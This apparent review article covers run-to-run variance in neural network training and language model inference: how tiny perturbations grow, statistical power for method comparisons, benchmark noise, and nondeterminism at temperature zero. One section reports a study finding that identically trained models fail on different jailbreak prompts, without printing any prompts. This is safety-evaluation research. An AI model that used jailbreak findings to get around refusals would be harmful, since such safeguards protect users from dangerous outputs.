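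Kwok and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, copied it at a chosen step, changed the copy's weights slightly and trained both to the end using deterministic operations and the same batches and augmentation. At initialization, changing a single weight by less than ordinary hardware noise was enough to make the two networks diverge. Small changes had a much weaker effect after only 125 of the 25,000 steps (0.5% of training). Halfway through training, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, had a measurable effect.

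Summers and Dinneen left the noise on until the end of training and measured the spread in accuracy, while Kwok and colleagues made a single change and mainly measured loss barriers.

### What a loss barrier measures

A loss barrier shows whether two networks lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. To measure it, researchers mix the two networks' weights in varying proportions and test each mixture. If A and B are the two sets of weights and L is the loss, the barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

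L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B).

If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the worst mixture has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.4. A barrier near zero means every mixture works about as well as the original networks, so the two models can be merged by averaging their weights.

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a high barrier between them. For example, suppose a network has two hidden neurons that each output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the weights into the neurons are 1 and −1, and the weights out of them are also 1 and −1, the network returns whatever number it receives. Swapping the neurons changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function unchanged. Halfway between the two versions, however, every weight is zero and the network always outputs zero, which creates a barrier due entirely to the order of the neurons.

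Permutation alignment corrects for this. An algorithm reorders one network's neurons, along with their weights, to match the other network as closely as possible, and researchers then measure the barrier again. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) describes a conjecture that separately trained networks all share one basin after the right reordering. Kwok and colleagues found that alignment didn't lower the barriers between their networks, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions. A better alignment algorithm might still find a match, although they consider this unlikely.

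### Why the two results are compatible

An earlier experiment helps separate the two differences because it had both continuing noise and barriers. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues copied a network partway through training and trained the copies to the end with different data orders and augmentation. When they made the copies at initialization, mixtures of the final networks were no better than random guessing, except for a small MNIST network. The barriers disappeared when they made the copies after 3% of training for a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, or after 20% for a 50-layer ImageNet network. Giving the CIFAR-10 copies the full training time produced the same result, so the barriers didn't disappear because later copies had less time to diverge. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural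 Networks* (2025) reports a similar trend for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100.

Frankle and colleagues also counted the images on which the final copies disagreed. For their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this number was about the same no matter when they made the copies, and it showed no relationship to the barriers. Two networks can therefore share a basin and still disagree as often as networks with a high barrier between them.

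In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan replicated the one-bit experiment by multiplying a single random weight by 1.001 at different points in training. Later changes caused less churn in the final model's predictions.

| Type of change | Effect on the barrier | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that continues to the end | Frankle and colleagues: none if it starts after the first 1.5% to 20% of training | Summers and Dinneen: nearly full spread if it starts after 10%; Frankle and colleagues: similar churn for almost any start |
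| One change, then identical training | Kwok and colleagues: much weaker after 0.5% | Jordan: less churn the later the change |

The choice of measure is enough to explain the apparent conflict between these results, because with continuing noise, barriers disappear early but differences in predictions remain. The type of noise also matters. A single late change causes less churn than an early one, while continuing noise keeps adding new differences. Ordinary GPU nondeterminism is continuing noise, so using deterministic operations only at the start of training is unlikely to make the final predictions much more repeatable.

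### Short training runs

A tiny change also takes time to grow. Jordan trained 4,000 CIFAR-10 networks for each combination of training length and source of randomness. After one epoch, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.33 percentage points when the initial weights, data order and augmentation all varied, and 13% to 23% less when only one of them did. By 64 epochs the difference had nearly disappeared, with standard deviations of 0.158 points for the initial weights alone and 0.160 for all three sources.

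Changing a single weight caused churn of 7.0% to 7.5% in short runs, compared with about 8.5% for new seeds. After 128 epochs, churn was 5.14% for a changed weight and 5.19% for new seeds. Jordan saw a similar effect from computing only the first step in FP16 instead of FP32.

The number of training steps is probably a better guide than the number of epochs to whether a tiny change will grow into a different model, although no experiment here varied the two separately. Language models often train for only about one epoch, but that epoch usually takes many thousands of steps, while one of Jordan's took only 100.

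### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a new task. Tiny changes might matter less at this stage because the model is past the sensitive start of training. Kwok and colleagues found that they mattered less for image networks trained on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning began from late checkpoints, changes of up to 1% of the initial weight scale produced no measurable barrier.

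In the same experiment, the weights still moved apart during fine-tuning. A change of 0.001% left the final networks 39.4 units apart, almost as far as the 40.4 units produced by a change a thousand times larger. Even so, both pairs of networks stayed in one basin.

More pretraining sometimes makes fine-tuning less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of BERT, a language model for tasks such as classifying text, taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the 2-million-step checkpoint had the highest barriers. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a billion-weight language model, on mathematics problems, and longer pretraining reduced stability in some cases. They suggest that models can overfit to their pretraining data and become more fragile, but they did not test this.

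Model size can also affect how much training runs differ. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Removing the estimated noise due to the test set's limited size reduced these to 0.21 and 2.08, so only the larger model's actual quality varied much between runs.

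### Language model pretraining

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on pretraining in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. They trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps, made small changes at ten checkpoints, and then trained each changed copy and the original on the same batches. Changing the weights by about 0.001% at step 2,000 altered the most probable next token in 35.7% of cases after 200 more steps. Of 128 texts generated by greedy decoding, fewer than 1% remained identical.

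This was almost invisible in the loss, which differed by at most 0.06 on average in tests lasting up to 2,000 steps. Many of the altered predictions were near-ties, where a small change can swap the two leading tokens without much effect on the average loss. Changes in individual answers can also cancel out. On 200 questions about everyday physics, 28 answers changed, but accuracy stayed at 56.0%.

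The same change at step 4,000 had little effect. After 1,000 more steps, 1% to 1.5% of the top predictions differed, compared with about 27% for the change at step 2,000. The most sensitive checkpoints in three runs with different seeds were at steps 1,500, 2,000 and 3,500, though the effect was much weaker in the third run.

Liu and colleagues developed a score to predict which checkpoints are sensitive, but the learning rate was a better predictor. Across the ten checkpoints, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the difference between the copies' updates, compared with 0.64 for the score. A link between learning rate and sensitivity also fits the late-onset experiment, since the schedule Summers and Dinneen describe implies that the learning rate was still about 98% of its maximum after 50 epochs. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kwok and colleagues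 found the greatest sensitivity at initialization, when it was still close to zero.

Changing AdamW's running averages had about as much effect as changing the weights. A run resumed from a checkpoint can therefore produce a different model if the optimizer state was restored only approximately, even if every weight was restored exactly.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to larger models. When Liu and colleagues continued training an existing OLMo model with 1.5 billion weights, similar changes altered only 2.3% of its top predictions, although about a third of its generated texts changed. The two experiments also differed in their data and training settings, so model size may not explain the different results.

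Randomness can have a much larger effect when training is already close to failure. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes four language model training runs that used deliberately corrupted data and differed only in their seeds. Two diverged and two stayed stable. With clean data, none of 20 seeds led to divergence.

There is little evidence on whether a language model's seeds are as interchangeable as those of a long-trained image classifier. In a hobby project described in Thomas's *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, loss varied more with new initial weights (a spread of 0.012) than with new random draws during training (0.009). Each figure comes from only three runs, so this is a weak hint at most. The five-run comparison in *Pre-training under infinite compute* found almost no difference between the effects of changing the initial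 weights and changing the data order.

### Testing a particular training run

If training is deterministic, a researcher can test for instability directly by copying a checkpoint, changing one weight slightly in the copy, training both versions on the same batches and measuring the churn between them. If that churn is similar to the churn between two runs with different seeds, the small change has grown about as far as it can.

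The change must be large enough that rounding doesn't erase it. If the program keeps weights in FP32 but computes with BF16 copies, changing the last bit of an FP32 weight may not change its BF16 copy. Multiplying the weight by 1.01 is safer, since adjacent BF16 values differ by less than 1%.

It is difficult to stop a tiny change from growing. Summers and Dinneen tried different learning rates, training lengths and optimizers, and limited the size of the gradients, but none of this made their networks noticeably more stable. Kwok and colleagues lowered the barriers with a wider, shallower network and a longer warm-up, but could not eliminate them at initialization. Liu and colleagues damped the optimizer at sensitive times, which reduced the share of changed predictions from 35.7% to 0.83% but raised the loss by 0.11. That increase is more than ten times the standard deviation between seeds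 in *Pre-training under infinite compute*.

Averaging predictions reduces the differences between runs but doesn't stop a tiny change from growing. Summers and Dinneen saved five versions of a network during a single run, each at a point where the learning rate had fallen to zero, and averaged their predictions. This reduced churn between runs from 10.7% to 6.1%. Also averaging the predictions for each image and its mirror image reduced it to 5.0%. Neither method lengthens training, but using five versions takes five times as much computation for every prediction, and adding the mirror images doubles that.

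## Deciding whether one method beats another when runs vary

When scores vary from run to run, the worse of two methods can score higher by luck. Pham and colleagues cite a published method that raised the accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 by 0.8 percentage points. Their own runs of the unmodified network differed by up to 2.9 points, even with every seed fixed.

They also checked how often researchers guard against this. Of 454 randomly sampled papers from leading conferences on AI, software engineering and computer systems, 225 trained and evaluated networks. Only 19.5% of those (±3 points) used repeated runs to measure variation. In the accompanying survey, people with more experience of deep learning were no more likely to know that results vary.

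Newer evidence covers narrower fields but suggests that the problem persists. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) found 415 papers that address randomness. Of these, 254 only acknowledge it, typically by reporting one average over several runs. The survey selected only papers that mention randomness, so it can't show how common repeated runs are in the whole field. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) also describes recent papers that give an average over seeds without the spread. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) found no repeated runs in the earlier papers it discusses on reducing false alarms in manufacturing.

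Limited compute is a common reason papers omit error bars. Some conferences ask authors on a checklist whether they report them. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which describes training AI agents to do machine learning research, answers "No" because repeating the full training runs would exceed the computing budget.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.25 points between runs, about what Summers and Dinneen measured on CIFAR-10. A researcher trains each method n times and compares the averages. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical distance from the true value, is

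0.25 × √(2/n).

With five runs per method it is 0.16 points, so a true improvement of 0.2 points is hard to distinguish from noise. The table covers the case where one method really is 0.2 points better, and its last column gives the chance that a test at the 5% level detects the difference. Such a test wrongly reports a difference between equally good methods 5% of the time.

| Runs per method | Standard error (points) | Chance that the worse method scores higher | Chance of detecting the improvement |
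|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 29% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 10% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4% | 43% |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.2% | 81% |

The chance of detecting a real difference is the power of the test, and researchers often aim for 80%. For a difference Δ and a standard deviation σ, this takes about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

runs per method. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In the example, n is 24.5, so the researcher needs 25 runs of each method, or 26 if the same runs also have to supply the estimate of σ. Halving the difference quadruples the number, so detecting 0.1 points takes about 100 runs of each.

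Small experiments also exaggerate the improvements they detect. With five runs per method, the averages must differ by at least 0.31 points to be significant. If the true improvement is 0.2 points, every significant improvement measured this way overstates it by at least half.

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two methods are equally good, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) covers equivalence tests, in which the researcher first chooses the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

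σ is rarely known in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about 10 seeds, from which the researcher estimates the spread and calculates how many runs the full experiment needs. Since an estimate from 10 runs is typically off by about 23% and n depends on its square, the calculated number of runs can easily be half as large again as necessary, or well short of it.

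### Pairing runs by seed

The researcher can also give both methods the same seed in each pair of runs and analyse the differences within pairs. If the two scores in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, the example needs 13 pairs instead of 25. With no correlation, pairing saves nothing.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) recommends pairing whenever possible, because it can help and does little harm. However, its appendix overstates the benefit by giving the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B. For independent runs the variances add, so the correct value is √(σ_A² + σ_B²).

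How much pairing helps probably depends on what the runs share. If both methods train and test on the same random split of the data, an unusually hard test set lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the effect. Sharing initial weights is less likely to help, because even a one-bit change can cause almost as much churn as new seeds, and a new method changes training far more. Pairing also requires a separate random number generator for each source of randomness, so that both methods receive the same data.

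Paired comparisons still require many different seeds. A single fixed seed makes a result repeatable, but it may happen to give one method better initial weights or a better data order, as *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) explains.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) gives an example with two methods for training language models on their own answers. The table compares the methods on the same 175 problems, using three training seeds. It counts the problems each model newly solved after training and those it could no longer solve.

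| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 27 gained, 19 lost | 23 gained, 17 lost | 22 gained, 10 lost |
| Majority vote | 20 gained, 11 lost | 19 gained, 29 lost | 18 gained, 24 lost |

A researcher who used only seed 0 would have concluded that both methods help. With the other two seeds, majority voting made the results worse.

### Varying everything at once

It might seem best to vary only the initial weights and hold everything else fixed, since this reduces the spread between runs. Bouthillier and colleagues show why it can make the average less reliable. Runs that share a data split or an initial setting also share its luck, and averaging more of them doesn't remove it. If k runs each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their mean is

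σ²/k + ρσ²(k − 1)/k.

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρσ². With a correlation of only 0.1, the average of 100 runs is about as precise as the average of 9 independent ones, and adding more runs can never make it more precise than the average of 10 independent ones.

Bouthillier and colleagues measured these effects on five tasks: classifying small images, marking objects in photographs, two tasks with short texts, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. They varied each source of randomness 200 times. They also resampled the data, changing which examples were used for training and testing, and repeated the search for hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers tune before training. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half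 as much, about as much as changing the data order or repeating the hyperparameter search.

The ideal experiment would vary everything in each run, including a new hyperparameter search. One hundred such runs took 1,070 hours. Searching once and varying everything else reduced the time to 21 hours. The table shows how many ideal runs would give an estimate as reliable as up to 100 runs of each shorter experiment.

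| What varies after a single hyperparameter search | Equivalent number of ideal runs |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 2 at best |
| Data split | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

Varying everything takes no more computation than varying the initial weights alone, so it is the better default. However, new data splits replace the standard test set, which makes it harder to compare scores with earlier papers. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) supports using several splits and finds that cross-validation, in which different parts of the data take turns as the test set, considerably reduces the noise in comparisons.

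Bouthillier and colleagues also propose judging an improvement by the probability that method A beats method B in a single pair of runs, with 75% as the threshold for a meaningful improvement. Detecting an improvement of that size takes 29 runs of each method, with a 5% risk of a false positive and a 5% risk of a false negative. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, 75% corresponds to an improvement of 0.24 points. With the 0.2-point improvement in the earlier example, A would beat B 71% of the time, just below the threshold.

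In simulations, comparing single runs missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and reported a false improvement 10% of the time. The new test, with 50 runs, missed about 30% and reported a false improvement about 5% of the time. A method can pass the test even if its true probability of winning is below the 75% threshold, because the test requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 50% but only the upper end to be above 75%.

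### When a better score is only luck

One network can score higher than another trained by the same program without being any better. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* tests this by splitting the CIFAR-10 test images in half. Fully trained networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the highest-scoring seeds exceeded 95%. But the network that scored highest on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

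Jordan explains this by showing that the networks' errors on different images are almost independent. In one example, 36.2% of 60,000 networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. A high score therefore mostly reflects good luck on individual images.

This also lets us predict the spread without repeating any runs. For a task with two classes, an error rate e and n test images, the standard deviation of accuracy should be about √(e/2n). With a 5% error rate, that is 0.16 percentage points for 10,000 images and 0.5 for 1,000. The formula assumes that the true accuracy of the networks hardly varies between runs, which was not the case after short training. After four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and Jordan estimates that 0.52 points would remain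 with unlimited test images.

For fully trained networks, training many times and keeping the one with the best test score achieves almost nothing. Comparing methods still requires repeated runs because test-set luck affects every score, but a larger test set can replace some of those runs. Jordan estimates the spread in true quality between runs at 0.033 points, so with unlimited test images, one run of each method would almost always identify a 0.2-point improvement.

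These results concern average accuracy on images like those in the training set. Networks with the same average can still differ on particular classes or groups of people, although small test groups explain much of the variation that Pham and colleagues and Zhuang and colleagues found. Unfamiliar data gives clearer evidence of real differences. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the spread in true accuracy at 0.034 points for ordinary photographs but 0.257 points for sketches of the same kinds of object. Networks that do equally well on photographs may therefore differ on sketches, and a team that plans to use one of them on such data should test that particular network.

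### Averaging models

Averaging predictions reduces the spread in accuracy as well as churn. Summers and Dinneen tried averaging over snapshots from a single run, over up to 20 separately trained networks, and over mirrored and cropped copies of each image (test-time augmentation).

| Method | Training runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Average reduction over five measures |
|---|---|---|---|
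| Single network | 1 | 0.26 | – |
| Two networks | 2 | 0.19 | 39% |
| Five networks | 5 | 0.12 | 67% |
| Ten networks | 10 | 0.11 | 76% |
| Five snapshots | 1 | 0.19 | 48% |
| Flipped and cropped images | 1 | 0.19 | 37% |
| Snapshots, flips and crops | 1 | 0.16 | 61% |

The 61% reduction is an average that includes measures such as churn. The spread in accuracy fell by 38%, from 0.26 to 0.16 points. By the formula above, detecting a 0.2-point improvement would then take about 11 runs instead of 27. The method used 81 crops of each image and five snapshots, so each prediction took at least 405 passes through a network. On MNIST and with a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the spread in accuracy hardly changed, and on ImageNet any change was within the margin of error.

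Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks makes a product's predictions more stable, but it doesn't help much in comparing methods. A researcher who trains five networks can average their scores instead, which reduces the standard error to 0.26/√5, or 0.12 points, the same as the spread for an ensemble of five. Averaging scores also measures how well a method's individual networks perform, whereas comparing ensembles may favour a method whose networks make more varied errors.

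### Language models

Researchers can rarely afford to pretrain a large language model repeatedly, so they often have to rely on spreads in scores between runs that others have measured. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-weight models that differed only in their initial weights. The table gives the spread of their scores on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The sampling error is how much a single model's score would typically change with a new set of similar questions. The last column is the smallest gap between two single runs that would be significant at the 5% level.

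| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between runs | Sampling error | Significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| MMLU, cloze version | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Big Bench (Hard) | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 | 3.1 |
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 | 6.0 |

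In Madaan and colleagues' results, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the sampling error on MMLU and Big Bench (Hard). They note that the spread between runs is generally well below the usual 95% confidence interval, but that interval extends 1.96 sampling errors in each direction. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when a fine-tuning run was repeated with new seeds, the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance. An error bar based only on the number of questions can therefore be much too small for comparing training methods. Sampling a finished model's answers at random adds further noise, which *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured at 5 to 15 points on small mathematics tests.

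Changing how researchers score the models can reduce the noise. In standard MMLU, a model gives the letter of the correct answer, and the 7-billion-parameter models still scored close to chance. The cloze version compares the probabilities of the answers' full texts, which gave higher scores and less than half the spread. Madaan and colleagues also recommend continuous measures, such as the probability of the correct answer, because with right-or-wrong scoring a small change in probability can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

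A measure with little noise is useful only if it also distinguishes between the methods. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared the spread between seeds with the spread between training datasets. The study trained 1,050 models, using three seeds for each combination of 14 model sizes and 25 datasets, which took about 820,000 GPU hours. For the one-billion-weight models, the largest in the study, the standard deviation between seeds on most benchmarks reached 2 points for some datasets.

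They mainly asked whether small models can be used to predict which dataset is best for a larger one. Results from models with 150 million weights correctly predicted the better of two datasets in about 80% of comparisons, judged by the average result of three models with a billion weights each, trained on each dataset. This percentage doesn't measure how much worse the wrong choices are. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) re-examined the same models and found that the share of correct comparisons never guaranteed a choice within one point of the best dataset.

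As with image classifiers, average scores can hide differences between runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was mostly stable, but on two sets of science questions the models' individual answers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. Two of the ten models at the largest size were outliers, and both had loss spikes during training. A researcher who had run only one of those ten seeds would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier.

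### Models that fail on different prompts

Safety tests usually examine one trained model, so it matters whether another run would have the same weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using the billion-weight models from DataDecide. They took three pretraining runs for each of the 25 datasets and safety-trained two copies of each model separately, on the same examples in different orders. They then collected 20 responses from each of the 150 resulting models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model comply with a harmful request. For each pair of models, they correlated the rates at which the two failed to refuse each prompt, correcting for the limited number of responses.

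| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data and pretraining seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Different data and different runs | 0.779 |

The second figure comes from only one dataset, on which Chang and colleagues repeated a run twice with its original seed. These reruns were only slightly more alike than runs with different seeds. Changes in hardware and software had no detectable effect, so ordinary GPU nondeterminism seems to have been enough to give the models different weaknesses.

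These weaknesses are lasting properties of each run, unlike the lucky scores on CIFAR-10. Chang and colleagues used only a model's pattern of refusals to match it to the other model from the same pretraining run, and they succeeded in all 75 cases. A prompt that fails on one model therefore may not fail on a retrained version, which may also have new weaknesses.

The average failure rate also varied enough to affect comparisons between datasets. When Chang and colleagues compared datasets using one model for each, the order was the reverse of that given by the full set of models in 23.4% of cases. A single model's failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 points, almost as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation between datasets. Using three pretraining runs reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

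Repeating only the safety training takes much less compute but reduces the error less. Chang and colleagues attribute 32% of the variance in failure rates to the pretraining run and 19% to the safety-training seed, though both estimates are imprecise. By those estimates, three rounds of safety training on one pretrained model would reduce the error only to about 3.0 points, because all three models would share the pretraining run's effect on the failure rate. A team that can do only one pretraining run can still compare methods of safety training on it, but the result may not hold for another pretraining run.

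## Measuring how much a language model's answers vary at temperature zero

A single trained model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Decoding at temperature zero is greedy and makes no random draws, so if the weights, prompt and settings stay the same, any variation is implementation noise. The noise is tiny, but it can lead to a completely different answer because each token depends on the ones before it.

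### How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

At each step, the network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If one token is far ahead, a rounding difference doesn't affect which one greedy decoding picks, but if two tokens nearly tie, it can reverse their order. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two BF16 runs on the same question, whose answers were identical up to this point:

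| Next token | Probability in one run | Probability in the other |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |

The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. For "know" and "have", this difference is ln(49.75 / 43.91), or about 0.125, in the first run and almost zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the scores lay in that range, "know" led by the smallest difference BF16 can represent there, and one rounding step was enough to remove its lead.

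One answer then continues from "know" and the other from "have". Because the network now receives different text for each answer, the two can diverge further without any more rounding differences.

Near-ties between tokens are vulnerable partly because of the softmax, which converts the tokens' scores into probabilities. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that the scores vary by similar amounts whether a token's probability is high or low. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes each probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. A δ of 0.125 therefore changes a probability of 50% by about 3.1 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only about 0.12 points.

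*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often tokens change in three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. In BF16, changing only the number of texts processed together changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts and the twentieth for 25%. The figures for FP16 were 0.4% and 3.6%, and in FP32 no token differed in any of the 5,610 comparisons for each model. If texts kept diverging at the BF16 rate, fewer than 6% would still match after 200 tokens.

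### Ways to measure agreement

Two answers can differ in wording and still reach the same conclusion, so researchers use several measures.

| Measure | Definition | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-string agreement | Share of questions for which all runs give exactly the same text | A different comma counts as much as a different answer |
| Parsed-answer agreement | Share of questions for which all runs give the same final answer | Depends on the program that extracts the answer |
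| First divergence | Position of the first token that differs between runs | Ignores whether the final answers differ |
| Spread of token probabilities | Standard deviation or range of a token's probability across runs | Ignores whether the text changes |
| Spread of accuracy | Standard deviation or range of the overall scores | Gains and losses on different questions cancel out |

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first two measures as TARr@N and TARa@N. TAR stands for total agreement rate, r for raw text, a for answer and N for the number of runs. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" agree under TARa@N but not under TARr@N.

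Both rates require all N runs to agree, so they fall as N grows and aren't comparable with churn, which compares two runs at a time. Suppose each run has a 95% chance of giving the usual answer to a question. Two runs then agree about 90% of the time, but ten runs all agree only about 60% of the time.

### Ten runs on the same questions

Atil and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral-8x7B on eight multiple-choice tasks with 100 to 282 questions each. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and ran every task ten times, with and without worked examples in the prompt. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. No model gave repeatable accuracy on every task.

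The results for GPT-4o, with examples in the prompt, show how much the measures can differ:

| Task | Same text in all runs | Same answer in all runs | Correct in at least one run | Correct in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Humorous changes to names | 0.0% | 95.2% | 93.2% | 88.4% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 89.0% | 57.8% |
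| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% | 88.0% | 44.0% |

On the task about humorous names, GPT-4o never gave the same text all ten times, but it nearly always chose the same answer. A reader might not notice the variation, but it could break a program that expects a fixed format.

The difference between the last two columns is the share of questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. In college mathematics, this was 44 of the 100 questions. If each of the 44 had an independent 50% chance of being right, the standard deviation of accuracy would be 3.3 points, and ten runs would typically span about 10 points. Independent changes in single answers are therefore enough to explain gaps roughly as large as those Atil and colleagues found.

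The abstract also reports a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance. The best possible performance counts a question as correct if any of the ten answers was right, and the worst only if all ten were, so the gap isn't a difference between two runs. Mixtral got 75% of the college mathematics questions right at least once but only 3% right every time, and the paper's discussion mistakenly presents this as a difference between the maximum and minimum accuracy. A model that guessed at random among four options would have a larger gap, about 94 points, even though each run would score around 25%.

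Longer answers agreed less often, as one would expect if every token is another chance for the runs to diverge. These experiments used hosted models, so Atil and colleagues couldn't see what varied between runs. When they ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the results were deterministic.

### Twelve hardware configurations

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on mathematics and programming problems, using hardware they controlled. They ran every combination of two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The table shows how one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied across the 12 configurations with greedy decoding.

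| Test | Format | Questions with diverging answers | Average position of first divergence | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | BF16 | 100% | 46 | 9.15 |
| | FP16 | 100% | 430 | 5.74 |
| | FP32 | 0% | – | 0 |
| MATH500 (500 problems) | BF16 | 99.6% | 65 | 1.04 |
| | FP16 | 86.0% | 395 | 1.12 |
| | FP32 | 5.8% | 1,826 | 0.12 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, is about 2.7 of the 30 problems. The paper's abstract calls this "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which readers could easily mistake for the gap between the best and worst configurations. For 12 scores to have that standard deviation, the gap must have been at least six problems, or 20 points. The abstract's difference of 9,000 tokens in response length is also a standard deviation, averaged over the problems. The paper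 later appeared at NeurIPS as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

The standard deviation of 9.15 points probably overestimates the typical spread. If the model's results on different problems were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 9.13 points, which would require a 50% chance of solving every problem. A real model solves some problems almost every time and others almost never, so its spread should be smaller. A standard deviation estimated from 12 scores is also typically off by about 21%. The other reasoning model had a standard deviation of 4.60 points in BF16, and the two models that answer without a long chain of thought had standard deviations of 1.71 and 1.92 points.

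On MATH500, nearly every BF16 answer diverged, but accuracy varied by only about 1 point. FP16 delayed the first divergence by more than 300 tokens but did not make accuracy more stable. After the text diverges, the model may still reach the same result through different steps. Where the result does change, the problems gained and lost largely cancel out over 500 problems.

Random sampling doesn't remove the noise, but averaging over many samples reduces its effect. With 64 sampled answers to each AIME problem, the average BF16 scores of the four models had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.9 points across six configurations. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times and reporting the average accuracy, answer length and error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend computing in FP32.

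### Token probabilities as a finer measure

Researchers who compare only accuracy across runs will miss rounding differences that don't change an answer. They can detect these differences by also comparing the probabilities of individual tokens. This comparison is valid only up to the first token that differs between runs, because after that the runs no longer have the same input.

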